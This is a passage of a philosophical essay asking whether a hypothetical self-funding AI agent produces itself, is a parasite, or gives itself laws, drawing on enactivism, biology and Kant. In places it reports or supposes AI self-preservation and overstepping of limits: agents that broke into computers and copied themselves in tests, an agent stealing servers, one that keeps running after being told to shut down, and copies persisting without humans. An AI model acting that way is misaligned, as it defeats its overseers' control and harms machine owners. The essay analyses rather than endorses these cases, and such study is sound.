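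Jaeger (2023), a biologist and philosopher, makes a more sweeping argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" because he thinks programs imitate what organisms do without being organised as organisms are. His most useful argument is that cells lack the separation between hardware and software that engineers maintain so that one computer can run many different programs. A cell's DNA encodes enzymes, including some that read the DNA.

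*Closing the Loop* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2024) calls this arrangement "semantic closure", a term from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee. A system has it if its symbols control the construction of the machinery that interprets them. The jobbing agent's weights are symbols that a chip interprets, but running the model doesn't build a chip, so the agent's loop includes its files but not its hardware.

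Jaeger then claims that an algorithm can't expend energy to persist, since anyone can store it, erase it and load it again. This is true of the file of weights, but less clearly true of the running agent, which spends money and uses electricity every hour to keep running. He also concludes that an AI with general intelligence is extremely unlikely to end up "running free outside its preconfigured computational environment". Lack of self-production is a poor reason to think so, because today's agents don't produce themselves either, yet in tests they have broken into other computers and left working copies there.

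*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) similarly combines three claims that need separating: that an AI agent could not maintain itself, reproduce or generate its own hardware. Agents have already repaired their own software and installed copies of themselves, so only the hardware claim still holds without qualification.

An agent might try to get around the problem by simulating a self-producing system. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, for instance with rules that rewrite other rules, but argues that the simulation would always be incomplete. López-Díaz and Gershenson are more optimistic. They present a mathematical model of a self-manufacturing system and argue that it is equivalent to a swarm of communicating automata. But they also call for computing architectures that convert between symbols and matter, which the jobbing agent's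 rented server does not do.

Froese and Ziemke set out what an AI would need in order to count as enactive in the full sense. They propose two design principles:

1. The system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description".
2. It must be able to actively regulate its interactions with the world in relation to a viability constraint.

The jobbing agent does well on the second principle, at least if the constraint can come from outside, which Froese and Ziemke allow for some research purposes. They call the first principle the "hard problem of enactive AI". It seems to rule out both designing the agent directly and evolving it with an algorithm that selects the best of many candidates, because in both cases a person has decided in advance what counts as the agent. Engineers would have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself, whereas the jobbing agent's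 developer chose its parts and connected them.

Materials may be a further obstacle. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, report an argument from Alvaro Moreno and his colleagues that artificial systems always need more outside design than they can supply themselves, because they consist of inert parts, while organisms start from molecules that already react with one another. Froese and Di Paolo reply that this argument is about metabolism, and that a machine might still form its own identity in the way a nervous system does. If they are right, the agent's self-reinforcing notes are a better starting point for such an identity than its income, though neither would make the agent autopoietic.

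Researchers are still interested in building such systems. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) want AI research to adopt four enactive ideas, including autonomy and embodiment.

### The functionalist reply

A functionalist can accept all of this and still deny that it matters for agency. Functionalists define mental states by how they connect inputs, other internal states and behaviour, whatever the system is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros associate this approach with Hilary Putnam, Allen Newell and Peter Carruthers, and concede that it makes it hard to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. For example, someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella is drawing an inference from what they know about the world. A language model can draw the same inference, and where its chips came from doesn't help explain how. Barandiaran and Almendros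 also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who requires only that an agent be able to act without outside control, and who describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence".

Barandiaran and Almendros object that this makes agency too easy to achieve. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, they say, but being blown towards it by the wind is not, even if the person ends up in the same place. A functionalist can draw that distinction too. The jobbing agent's internal states explain why it takes a job when it compares two offers, consults its notes and accepts the more profitable one, but not when a fault in the marketplace assigns it one. The bicycle example therefore doesn't show that agency requires self-production.

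Functionalism doesn't make the agent a self-producing system. A functionalist might argue that whatever plays the role of metabolism is metabolism, and that paying rent plays that role for the agent. But part of metabolism's role is to make and replace the system's components, and manufacturers and technicians do that for the agent's hardware.

Counting the server as part of the agent's mind does not help either. On the extended mind hypothesis, thinking can include things outside the body. *Extended Life* (Di Paolo, 2010), a set of slides, reports the philosopher Michael Wheeler's argument that this hypothesis is incompatible with enactivism, because enactivists confine life, and therefore mind, within the organism's membrane. If Wheeler is right and the functionalist chooses the extended mind, a server could be part of the agent's mind, as a notebook could be part of its owner's memory.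 The agent would still have rented the server rather than produced it, just as the owner bought the notebook rather than making it.

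## Does reliance on human infrastructure make such an agent a parasite?

The jobbing agent rents its server instead of building it, but relying on others can't be enough to disqualify it, because every organism relies on others. Hernández and Vecchi (2019) argue in *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment* that probably no living thing makes all of its own components. Mammals have to eat some of the amino acids from which they build proteins, humans can't make several vitamins, and birds swallow stones to help them digest. In *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, Reynolds and Baedke (2025) use research on metabolism and microbes to rethink enactivism.

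Everything that produces itself depends on something else, so dependence alone can't rule out self-production. Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, argues that closure does not mean self-sufficiency. The kind of help a system receives therefore matters more than the amount.

### Supplies and structures

An organism can take in matter and energy from outside and still build the structures that put them to use. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) describes a circular dependence in which energy does work only if some structure channels its release, and building that structure takes work. Living things build such structures as well as using them, while a car only uses them.

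Even organisms that build everything they work with commonly depend on outside supplies. The cases below run from least to most dependent.

| Case | What it takes in | Who builds the structures that do its work |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Light, carbon dioxide, water and minerals | The plant |
| Animal | Food, including amino acids it can't make | The animal |
| Tapeworm | Food that its host has already digested | The tapeworm |
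| *Rickettsia*, a bacterium that lives inside cells | Many ready-made nutrients and some of its energy | The bacterium |
| Virus | Raw materials, energy and protein-building machinery | The host cell, partly to the virus's instructions |
| Jobbing agent | Electricity, network access and a working computer | Manufacturers, to their own designs, apart from the agent's software |

A tapeworm has no mouth or gut and absorbs nutrients through its skin, but it grows its own muscles, nerves and eggs from them. The species of *Rickettsia* that causes typhus has lost so many genes that it can't live outside a host cell, and it can import ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. But it makes its proteins with its own ribosomes.

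A virus has no ribosomes, so the host cell builds all its proteins. Often the host also supplies the polymerase, the enzyme that transcribes the virus's genes. Biologists compiling the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, therefore couldn't cleanly separate the virus's processes from the host's. *Representing virus-host interactions and other multi-organism processes in the Gene Ontology* describes most of these processes without assigning them to either the virus or the host.

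According to *Schrödinger and the Possible Existence of Different Types of Life*, common viruses have between 4 and 15 genes, but mimivirus, which infects amoebae, has 1,018, including some for metabolic tasks that biologists had thought only cells performed. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* places synthetic cells, parasites, symbionts and viruses on a continuum of autonomy and proposes measuring autonomy by withdrawing the host's support one piece at a time.

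Bich describes a case that resembles the agent more than a tapeworm does. Suppose that, before there was life, two catalysts each helped to make the other but couldn't make a membrane to hold the mixture together. The mixture might have persisted in a tiny pore in a rock. Bich counts it as closed in a basic way, even though it had no influence on how the pore formed. The agent's scaffold and notes likewise help to produce each other inside a machine they had no part in making.

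However, the server does much more for the agent than the pore does for the mixture. The pore keeps the molecules close together, and the catalysts carry out the chemistry. When the agent rewrites a note, the server's chips carry out every step.

### What viruses and prions have in common with the agent

Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but theorists of autonomy generally deny that viruses produce themselves. *Towards new concepts for a biological neuroscience of consciousness* lists three tests for autopoiesis, or self-production, from the enactivist Evan Thompson: a boundary, an internal network that makes the components, and mutual dependence between the two. A bacterium passes all three tests, while a virus passes only the first. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, pass only the first two.

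*A Universal Definition of Life* (Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno, 2004) defines a living being as an autonomous system capable of open-ended evolution. The definition includes a mule, which is sterile but rebuilds its body every day, and excludes a virus, which can leave an enormous number of offspring but has no metabolism. An agent that copies itself successfully is more like the virus than the mule.

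López-Díaz and Gershenson are slightly more generous to viruses. They say that a virus or prion on its own is not autonomous, because it doesn't regenerate all the constraints it needs to continue, but that it can take part in agent-like processes together with a host. They also rate systems on closure and purpose, and present the ratings as hypotheses to test. They give a standalone language model the same ratings as an isolated virus, with no closure and no purpose that is fully its own.

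Others object to how this debate treats dependence. *What is life?* argues that viruses are alive, partly because their genes contain the instructions for making more of them, although the host has to supply other things. The philosophers John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley think that a virus is alive while it is collaborating with a host. *The social life of viruses* criticises the biologist Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan for excluding viruses from life because they aren't autopoietic. It objects that this exclusion treats reproduction as something organisms do unassisted. These are good reasons not to make independence a condition of life, but they don't help the agent's claim to self-production, because they don't show that a virus builds its own ribosomes.

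A prion may be a closer comparison than a virus. Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal proteins of the same kind misfold too, as in mad cow disease. A virus gets its host to build new parts encoded by the virus's own genes, such as its outer shell, while a prion only changes the shape of proteins the host has already built for itself. Similarly, when the agent copies itself, it only changes the contents of a server that has already been built.

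Comparing the agent to a prion understates its other abilities, since the agent can correct its own mistakes and look for a cheaper host, while a prion can't. But if "parasite" suggests a tapeworm or a flea, the word overstates the agent's self-production, because those animals build their own bodies.

### Can a paying customer be a parasite?

In biology, a parasite benefits from its host and harms it. If both partners benefit, biologists call the relationship mutualism, and if one benefits while the other is unaffected, commensalism. These categories depend on who benefits and who is harmed, not on whether an organism builds its own parts. A tapeworm builds its own body but is still a parasite, while the bacteria that make amino acids for aphids can't live on their own but are useful to their hosts.

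The jobbing agent pays $24 a day for its server, which is presumably more than the server costs the hosting company. Its customers get their web shops repaired. As long as the work is good and everyone knows what they are buying, this is trade. It resembles the partnership between plants and soil fungi, in which the plant provides carbon and the fungus provides nitrogen and phosphate.

If the agent broke into a server instead of renting one, it could fairly be called a parasite, even with no change to its software. It would save $24 of its $30 daily costs, and its surplus would rise from $10 to $34. The server's owner would pay for the electricity and lose the use of the machine. Criminals already do this with programs that mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and the experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built also spread by taking over machines.

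Bich's account also distinguishes these cases by control. Organisms that only exchange supplies depend on each other weakly, because neither controls how the other works. The relationship is closer when one controls processes inside the other. Paying rent is an exchange of supplies, whereas a worm that takes over a server controls what runs on it. The worm therefore resembles a biological parasite more than a paying agent does, in both the control it has and the harm it does.

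Some cases are harder to classify. An agent that lives on donations costs its donors money, but they may enjoy giving it. An agent that delivers broken code and keeps the fee exploits its customers but deals honestly with its host. If the jobbing agent takes work from human freelancers by charging less, they lose income, but biologists would call that competition rather than parasitism.

None of this affects self-production, because a stolen server is as ready-made as a rented one.

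### One copy, a line of copies, or the whole economy?

A single agent may be the wrong unit to examine. Hernández and Vecchi raise this problem for organisms that have come to depend on each other. If two organisms share a structure that both need, the closed system might be either one or the partnership between them. For software, the main candidates are a line of copies, a company and the industrial economy.

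A line of copies can outlast every machine it runs on. *Are Viruses Taxonomic Units?* quotes the virologist Macfarlane Burnet, who thought a virus was less like an individual organism than "a stream of biological pattern" that borrows a new life from each host. This also describes a line of agents well, though the line still depends on servers it doesn't build. Someone trying to remove the agent would need to target the whole line, since deleting one copy achieves little.

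A company that includes people has a better claim to producing itself than the agent alone. Suppose a hosting company runs the agent. Its technicians replace failed disks, its managers hire new technicians, and the agent's earnings help pay them all. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against inferring from such coordination that the group is an agent. They require evidence that the group regenerates its own constraints, has its own standard of success, and can sense and control more than its members' combined abilities would allow. The company might meet some of these conditions, but it still depends on other firms for its chips.

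The economy that makes the chips comes closest to closure. Chip factories contain computers whose chips came from chip factories, and power stations supply electricity to the mines and steelworks that provide material for new power stations. Because these structures help to make or maintain one another, the economy plausibly has closure of constraints. This is more than the closed loop of processes that *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) attributes to candles and the water cycle.

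Critics might say this shows that the definition is too broad. In *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, Rider defends it against that general charge, arguing that the model is deliberately abstract and that critics have misunderstood it. On this view, it is acceptable for a very general model to fit an economy as well as a cell, as long as nobody concludes that the economy is alive.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann went much further in *Social Systems* (1984), where he described societies as autopoietic. In his theory, a society consists of communications, and people's minds and bodies belong to its environment. Each communication makes further ones possible, as when a question leads to an answer and the answer to an objection. He later applied the idea to the economy, with payments as its basic components. A payment leaves the recipient with money to spend, which makes another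 payment possible.

The jobbing agent fits Luhmann's account of the economy. The customer's payment to the agent and the agent's payment to its host both belong to the chain of payments, even though one of the parties is a program. An economy in which agents paid only other agents could be just as autopoietic as the present one. But the components that Luhmann's economy produces are payments, so even if he is right, his theory doesn't explain how new servers get made.

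Maturana objected that communications don't produce communications, because it takes people to communicate, and that a theory of society shouldn't leave people out. Varela's complaint about confusing autopoiesis with autonomy also applies, since a payment doesn't build the next payment the way a ribosome builds an enzyme. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), Maturana and Varela wrote that an organism's cells exist for the sake of the organism, whereas a human society exists for the sake of its members. Treating the economy as an organism is morally worrying because it makes it easy to forget this and regard people as replaceable parts.

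The first two objections count against Luhmann's version more than against the claim about factories and power stations, because these do make physical things. But that larger system includes the people who operate it and depends on soil, water and climate. Cabello, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Its Limits in Social-Ecological Systems*, want to extend the concept of autonomy to cover this dependence on ecosystems and the planet.

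Calling the economy self-producing would not make the agent self-producing. Similarly, Ruiz-Mirazo and his co-authors say that the whole network of living things maintains and produces itself, but that only individual organisms are autonomous agents. At most, the agent might be a functional part of the economy. Under Moreno and Mossio's conditions, as given in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a closed organisation that also helps to maintain it. An agent that keeps web shops running might qualify. It would then be less like a parasite than like an organ such as the heart, which doesn't produce itself either.

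This could change if the dependence became mutual. If power companies and chip factories could no longer operate without AI agents, it would be natural to treat people and agents as a single unit, much as biologists treat a cell and its mitochondria as one organism.

### How long would the copies last without people?

Withdrawing support is a good way to find out what a system depends on. Suppose everyone permanently stops working tomorrow, leaving a thousand copies of the jobbing agent running in data centres around the world.

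The agent would have no new customers, and a copy with only a small reserve would run out of money within days. If the hosting companies' billing systems kept working, they might automatically shut the agent down.

Electricity would probably fail at about the same time or sooner, because operators have to keep supply and demand in balance and many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel. In April 2025 the grid in mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, even with staff on duty, and engineers took until the next morning to restore most of it. With nobody to restart it, a grid that failed like this would stay off. Data centres have batteries that last minutes and diesel generators that typically have enough fuel for half a day to a few days. Most of the copies would therefore stop within a week or so. A few near automated hydroelectric dams might last weeks or months, until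 a storm brought down a power line.

So far this shows only that the agent needs supplies, and a tapeworm would also die if its host stopped eating. But when biologists have grown some tapeworms in laboratory dishes, the worms went on building their bodies from the nutrients they received. A fairer test is whether the agent's hardware would last if it had unlimited electricity but no one repaired it.

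Such an agent would last for quite a long time without human repairs. In 2018 Microsoft's Project Natick sank a sealed container of 855 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for just over two years. The container received power from the shore, but nobody could open it for repairs. Six of the servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land. The container held dry nitrogen instead of air, which may have helped.

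Those servers didn't have the powerful graphics chips that the jobbing agent needs, which fail more often. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models covers 54 days of training on 16,384 such chips. Faults in the chips and their memory caused 220 unplanned interruptions, a yearly rate of about 9 per 100 chips. Some of these faults may have disappeared after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure is probably lower.

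Suppose each of the thousand copies runs on its own server, with its own solar panels and batteries, and its model needs four chips. If 9% of chips fail each year, all four would survive the first year in 69% of the servers. Half of the servers would be out of action after about 22 months, and about 23 would still work after ten years. Losses would probably be higher in the later years, because fans wear out and batteries and inverters often need replacing after 10 to 15 years. The copies could reduce wear, though, by keeping most machines switched off until they needed them.

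| Where the copies run | What fails first | Rough survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data centres | Grid power, then generator fuel | Hours to about a week |
| Data centres near automated hydroelectric dams | Local power lines or equipment | Weeks to months |
| Sites with their own solar panels and batteries | Chips, fans, batteries and inverters | Years, possibly more than a decade |

These are rough estimates, and the second row is the least certain. If smaller models learn to copy themselves reliably, they might also keep running on household devices in homes with solar power and batteries. But in every case the number of working machines can only fall. A colony of bacteria with enough food can grow indefinitely because the bacteria make new cells, not just new copies of their DNA.

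A line of agents could therefore run for years without any maintenance, if it had its own power, and still not produce itself. (How much harm it could do in that time is a separate question.)

### Robots that repair and build

Robots could keep an agent running for longer than these estimates well before they could make it self-producing. Alibaba has described a robot that replaces failed disks in its data centres. With a warehouse of spare parts and robots that could also change chips, fans and batteries, the solar-powered copies might last for decades. The robots would wear out too and have to repair one another, and eventually the spare parts would run out.

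Making new parts is much harder. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used robots to build robots, in factories that can reportedly run unattended for weeks. But people supply the components, including the chips, and maintain the factories. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that a factory can build robots without being autonomous itself.

Chips are probably the hardest of these structures to make. Modern chip factories already move silicon wafers between machines automatically, but technicians maintain the machines and engineers correct the process when it drifts. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto the wafers, have about 100,000 parts from a worldwide network of suppliers. A line of agents could try to manage with simpler chips. Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with about 100 transistors in his parents' garage in 2021, but the graphics chips that Meta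 used have 80 billion each.

AI could shorten the time this takes by designing robots, controlling them and solving problems in the factory. But the materials would still have to be mined, and the machines built and tested. No publicly known chip factory runs without technicians, let alone with robots that also build its equipment.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, puts more emphasis on energy. He distinguishes bacteria from viruses by the bacteria's ability to process energy, and suggests regulating machines that seek energy directly from their environment. But a computer with a solar panel already gets energy that way, and it can't make another panel. He also imagines a simple robot that comes closer to having this missing ability, since it produces its own replacements and spreads like an invasive species without needing much intelligence.

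If robots, mines, power plants and chip factories could one day maintain and rebuild one another without human workers, there would be a strong case that together they formed a system that produced itself. The jobbing agent's model might control that system. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow that a language model could become a component of such a system, but any agency would then belong to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

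## Does keeping itself going make an agent able to give itself laws?

Suppose engineers built a system of robots, mines and chip factories that kept rebuilding itself, with the jobbing agent's model in control. That system would produce itself, but it might never ask whether it ought to do what it was doing. Kant treated self-production and self-legislation as separate matters. He explained what it means to give oneself laws in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) and discussed organisms in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790).

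### Acting on a law of one's own

Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same prices as everyone else. If he does this because a reputation for honesty brings in trade, he does what duty requires, but he would have no reason to continue if cheating paid better. If he does it because he thinks it wrong to cheat people, he acts from duty.

Kant calls the principle on which a person acts a maxim. His test for maxims, the categorical imperative, is to act only on a maxim that one could also will as a universal law. Take someone who is short of money and thinks of borrowing some with a false promise to repay it. The test goes as follows:

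1. State the maxim: "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know I can't."
2. Imagine that everyone acts on this maxim.
3. Ask whether one could still will the maxim in that world.

One couldn't, because nobody would believe such promises, so nobody would lend money to people who made them.

For Kant, a will is autonomous if it is "a law to itself", meaning that it can choose its maxims by whether they could be laws rather than by what it wants. The opposite is heteronomy, in which the law comes from somewhere else, such as a ruler, a god or even the person's own inclinations. Heteronomous principles are conditional, such as "I ought not to lie if I want to keep my reputation".

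Kant's idea of autonomy is stricter than the everyday one, in which a choice is autonomous if it expresses what a person really wants. Schaab explains in *Kant on Autonomy of the Will* that no empirical cause may determine a free will, not even the parts of a person's nature that seem to make them who they are.

A drive to survive is therefore heteronomous even when it is one's own. Kant says people have a duty to preserve their lives, but that most do so because they want to live, and that acting for this reason has no moral worth. Someone who has lost all wish to live but stays alive out of duty acts on a principle. So two people can take equally good care of themselves while only one acts on a law.

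Acting from inclination doesn't show that someone lacks autonomy, though. In an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, a person can pay taxes heteronomously, to avoid a penalty, or autonomously, because it is right. According to *About the Groundwork*, a commentary on Kant's book, she and Thomas Hill disagree about how to read heteronomy, and Kant's text is too unclear to settle it. Either way, unlike a bacterium, someone who pays out of fear could have acted on principle.

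Schaab points out that Kant distinguishes making a law binding from deciding its content. Kant seems to have thought that nobody decides the content of the moral law, because reason alone settles it, so people can give themselves the law without being able to repeal it. Scholars disagree about whether the will makes the law binding or only recognises that it is, but an autonomous being must at least be able to recognise the law and be moved by it. One can accept this requirement without accepting Kant's test for moral principles.

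### Do needs create norms?

An argument from self-maintenance to self-legislation needs two steps. The first is that a system that must work to keep existing has norms. The second is that a system with norms can give itself laws.

Enactivists such as Di Paolo and Evan Thompson defend the first claim by appealing to viability norms, such as the one that makes sugar good for a bacterium. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) describes a case that Barandiaran and his co-authors use to show why such norms matter. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from inside the person, but nobody counts them as the person's actions. Enactivists say this is because the tremors don't serve any of the person's own values, while reaching for a glass of water does.

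Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) use a similar idea to explain biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping helps maintain the body, which maintains the heart, so pumping is the heart's function. The noise contributes nothing to that maintenance, so a silent heart that pumped normally would not be malfunctioning. This explains what a heart is supposed to do without referring to a designer.

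The usual objection is that such accounts describe needs but give no reasons. A dandelion needs water in the sense that it will die without it. A gardener who knows this has no reason to water it unless she also wants it to live. The dandelion has no reason to take up water either, if a reason is something one can take into account.

The enactivists could reply that they meant what is good for the dandelion, not reasons for gardeners. The dandelion's activity is directed at staying alive, so water is good for it. This seems right, since a bacterium that follows a useless molecule and starves has failed by a standard that no observer made up. But a standard for judging a thing's behaviour is different from a reason the thing could act on. Tomczyk contrasts the enactivists with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that an agent must be able to justify its actions by its reasons, and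 so must have the concepts of truth and falsity. The enactivists require less because they want to count simple organisms as agents. Self-maintenance can give a system norms in their sense, but not in Davidson's.

### From norms to laws

A being can give itself a law only if it can consider a principle, ask whether there is good reason to follow it, and refuse if there isn't. A bacterium swims towards sugar but can't consider the rule "swim towards sugar", because it can't represent the rule apart from following it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that a single cell's reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of cell it is, not on what it has learned as an individual. They therefore credit it with self-regulation but not authenticity, their term for behaviour that reflects an individual's own history. They regard Kantian self-governance as more advanced than either, and think it requires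 some form of consciousness.

Having more at stake doesn't make an agent better able to question its norms. A starving bacterium may die, but it is no more able to question its norms than a well-fed one. A bacterium never faces the question of whether to go on living, because being a living bacterium consists in doing the things that keep it alive.

A person can question whether to put survival first. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a ruler who orders a man to give false evidence against an innocent person or be put to death. He may not be sure he would refuse, but he has to admit he could. His need to survive counts in favour of lying. If all his norms came from that need, he would have nothing to weigh against it.

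People can also legislate for themselves while doing very little to maintain themselves. A patient who needs a ventilator to breathe and nurses to feed and wash her can still decide that she must keep a promise, or that she will refuse further treatment. Barandiaran and Almendros also discuss a hospital patient, but to argue that a nurse's care isn't the patient's own action, even if it serves the patient's goals. That is true of the care, but agreeing to it or refusing it is the patient's own action.

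In these human cases, the ability to legislate doesn't rise and fall with the amount of self-maintenance, and people can use it against their own survival. But the patient's cells are still making their own parts, and someone who dies for a principle had a living body when they made the decision. The cases therefore leave open whether something that had never been alive could have the ability.

### Does self-legislation need a living body?

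Life and self-legislation can be connected without one implying the other. Kant himself only draws analogies. He says that organisms have a remote analogy with human purposes, and he compares pure reason to an organised body in which each part exists for the sake of the rest. He also describes, by analogy with nature, a "kingdom of ends", an ideal community of people who make laws for themselves and one another. An enactivist can make such comparisons without committing a fallacy, but they are no evidence that an agent that funds itself also gives itself laws.

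A stronger view is that life is necessary for self-legislation, though not sufficient. Every being known to legislate for itself is an organism. Some Kantians say this is because an artefact gets all its purposes from its maker, so it can malfunction but can't disobey. A police robot that gives a driver the wrong fine has made an error, whereas a human officer could also do it on purpose. On this view, an organism has at least one goal of its own, staying alive, and more complex goals can build on it.

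The observation about known cases is weak evidence, because all known organisms belong to one family tree. Every being known to legislate for itself also has DNA, but few people would infer that self-legislation requires DNA. Kant thought that the moral law holds for all rational beings, including a divine will with no body to maintain. The comparison with the robot is better, but it depends on what the machine can do. Language models already refuse some instructions and give reasons for refusing. The question is then whether they refuse because of those reasons, and we can't answer it just by knowing that they are artefacts.

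Other Kantians argue that practical reason can't be artificial because it requires moral feeling. Kant says that in human beings, respect for the law has to be a feeling because it must counteract inclinations that are based on feeling. Schaab notes that this applies only to beings with such inclinations, and that a perfectly rational being wouldn't need respect to motivate it. A machine without feelings might therefore not need respect either. But it would still need a will, and lacking inclinations doesn't provide one, since a stone also lacks inclinations and has no will.

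Self-legislation might also grow out of simpler kinds of autonomy. Barandiaran and Almendros trace a person's identity partly to habits, and they use themselves as an example of goals that go beyond biological values. Someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles to get a paragraph about GPT right, even though this doesn't help sustain their metabolism. A child's development seems to follow a similar path. An infant cries when hungry. Later she learns to talk, adults ask her why she did things, and eventually she can ask herself whether wanting something is a good enough reason to take it.

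This is plausible as a history of how people come to give themselves laws. But a child becomes able to do so by learning a language and learning to give reasons. A puppy also has a metabolism, and it never develops this ability. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human reason-giving without having a metabolism. Tomczyk suggests that adaptive agency might emerge from non-biological processes. If self-legislation could as well, an AI agent might acquire it through language, and paying its own hosting bill might contribute nothing.

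### Changing goals and editing code

Engineering autonomy is much weaker than self-legislation. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, says that it is what people in AI and robotics generally mean by "autonomy". The full version of his paper, *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), contrasts this with the philosophical sense, in which an autonomous being decides for itself what its goal or principle will be. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the difference to Greek, linking "autonomy" to the word for law and "automaton" to movement. (Barandiaran and Almendros trace "automaton" to a word meaning "self-willed", so the etymology doesn't settle much.)

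*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead judges autonomy by whether anyone keeps authority over how an agent pursues its goals. By this test, an agent can be autonomous even if someone else wrote its goals and could still switch it off. The jobbing agent is delegated while its developer keeps the authority to revoke its instruction, and it becomes autonomous if he gives up that authority, without any change to its software. This is a sensible way to decide whom an agent answers to, but it doesn't measure self-legislation, since a wild tapeworm answers to nobody and still can't examine its goals.

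Qu and colleagues assume that self-sovereign agents have fixed top-level goals because this makes the risks easier to analyse. They don't recommend fixed goals as a design, and they consider agents that develop new top-level goals an open research problem.

Such an agent can change much about itself while its goal stays fixed. It monitors its profits, failures and bans, proposes a change to its methods or code, tests and installs it, and reverses it if results get worse. At every stage, it judges the change by whether it serves the goal. This is close to the philosopher David Hume's view that reason is a slave to the passions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains that Kant agreed that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but thought it could do more.

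Editing one's own code is therefore not self-legislation in itself. If the jobbing agent rewrites its scaffold so that it can bid for work in Portuguese, it has found a new means to the same end. Deleting the instruction to keep earning would be a bigger change, but the reason for the deletion would matter:

- A clean-up script might have removed the line by mistake.
- A customer might have tricked the agent into removing it.
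- The agent might have found that donations would keep it running more reliably than work.
- The agent might have concluded that it should stop earning because the only work left to it was dishonest.

Only the last case would involve a principle, and the deletion would count as self-legislation only if the agent also applied that principle to similar cases.

An agent that drops an assigned goal in order to survive isn't giving itself laws either. Suppose the developer tells the jobbing agent to shut down at the end of the year and leave its money to a charity, and the agent keeps running. It has only exchanged the goal it was given for another that it hasn't examined, though its disobedience may look like independence. An employee who steals because he is afraid of poverty does much the same. An agent can also give itself a law and obey a human, for example by shutting down because it judges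 that the money isn't its own to spend.

The same applies to Qu and colleagues' warning that a self-funding agent might drift into crime because crime pays better. Its developer might not have wanted or foreseen this, but the agent would be pursuing income rather than following a law it had given itself.

Many researchers have doubted that an AI could rationally change its final goal at all. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, describes the argument as it applies to an agent that always maximises its expected utility. Suppose its goal is to maximise a quantity U, and it considers replacing this with a different quantity, V. It has to evaluate the replacement by its present goal, U. If it keeps U, its later actions will aim at U, and if it adopts V, they won't. So it will normally expect that:

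expected U if it keeps U ≥ expected U if it adopts V

If the jobbing agent cared only about profit and could expect to earn $10 a day, it would see adopting the goal of writing free software as a loss of $10 a day, however worthwhile the software was.

*Fully autonomous AI* argues that this view rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world better. Totschnig argues that this is possible in principle, not that existing systems do it. Suppose, for example, that the developer told the agent to serve a company's interests, and the agent later learns that the company no longer exists. The agent then has to work out what the instruction now requires, if anything.

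The argument about maximisers also fits the jobbing agent poorly. The agent's goal is a sentence in a text file. A language model interprets that sentence afresh at each reading, so the goal could change through misreading or persuasion as well as reflection. Totschnig is probably right that final goals can change, but a change of goal alone is not self-legislation.

Choosing one's own goals isn't enough for autonomy in Kant's sense either. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* defines "strong autonomy" as the ability to set one's own goals and values and revise them when necessary. Some computer scientists similarly call an agent autonomous if it generates goals from its desires or preferences. An agent could meet both definitions by always pursuing whatever it wanted most at the time, which Kant would call heteronomy.

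### Inherited constitutions

Automaton, the open-source agent that stops when it can't pay, has a written constitution of three laws. The first, which overrides the others, forbids it to harm a human or deceive anyone. The second requires it to earn its existence through honest work and to "Accept death rather than violate Law One". Under the third, it must be honest about what it is but owes strangers nothing. Conway Research describes these laws as immutable, and every copy inherits them.

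The agent can change almost everything else. It can edit its source code while running, and it writes and revises a file about its own identity, SOUL.md. It also writes the first instruction for each copy it makes. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* notes that the copies inherit the constitution but develop their own identities and survival strategies. It adds that having a constitution doesn't make an AI aligned, which would mean reliably acting as people intend.

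Franz argues in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous* that AI systems follow only what Kant calls hypothetical imperatives, which tell an agent what to do if it wants to achieve some end. He concludes that they aren't autonomous, and suggests that they may be heteronomous only in a derivative sense, as tools of beings that set ends. Automaton's first law doesn't fit this scheme easily, because it isn't conditional on anything the agent wants. But unconditional wording doesn't make a rule a categorical imperative. The agent might follow it only because the text is in its prompt and training has made it follow such texts, much as a soldier can obey an unconditional order without asking whether it is right.

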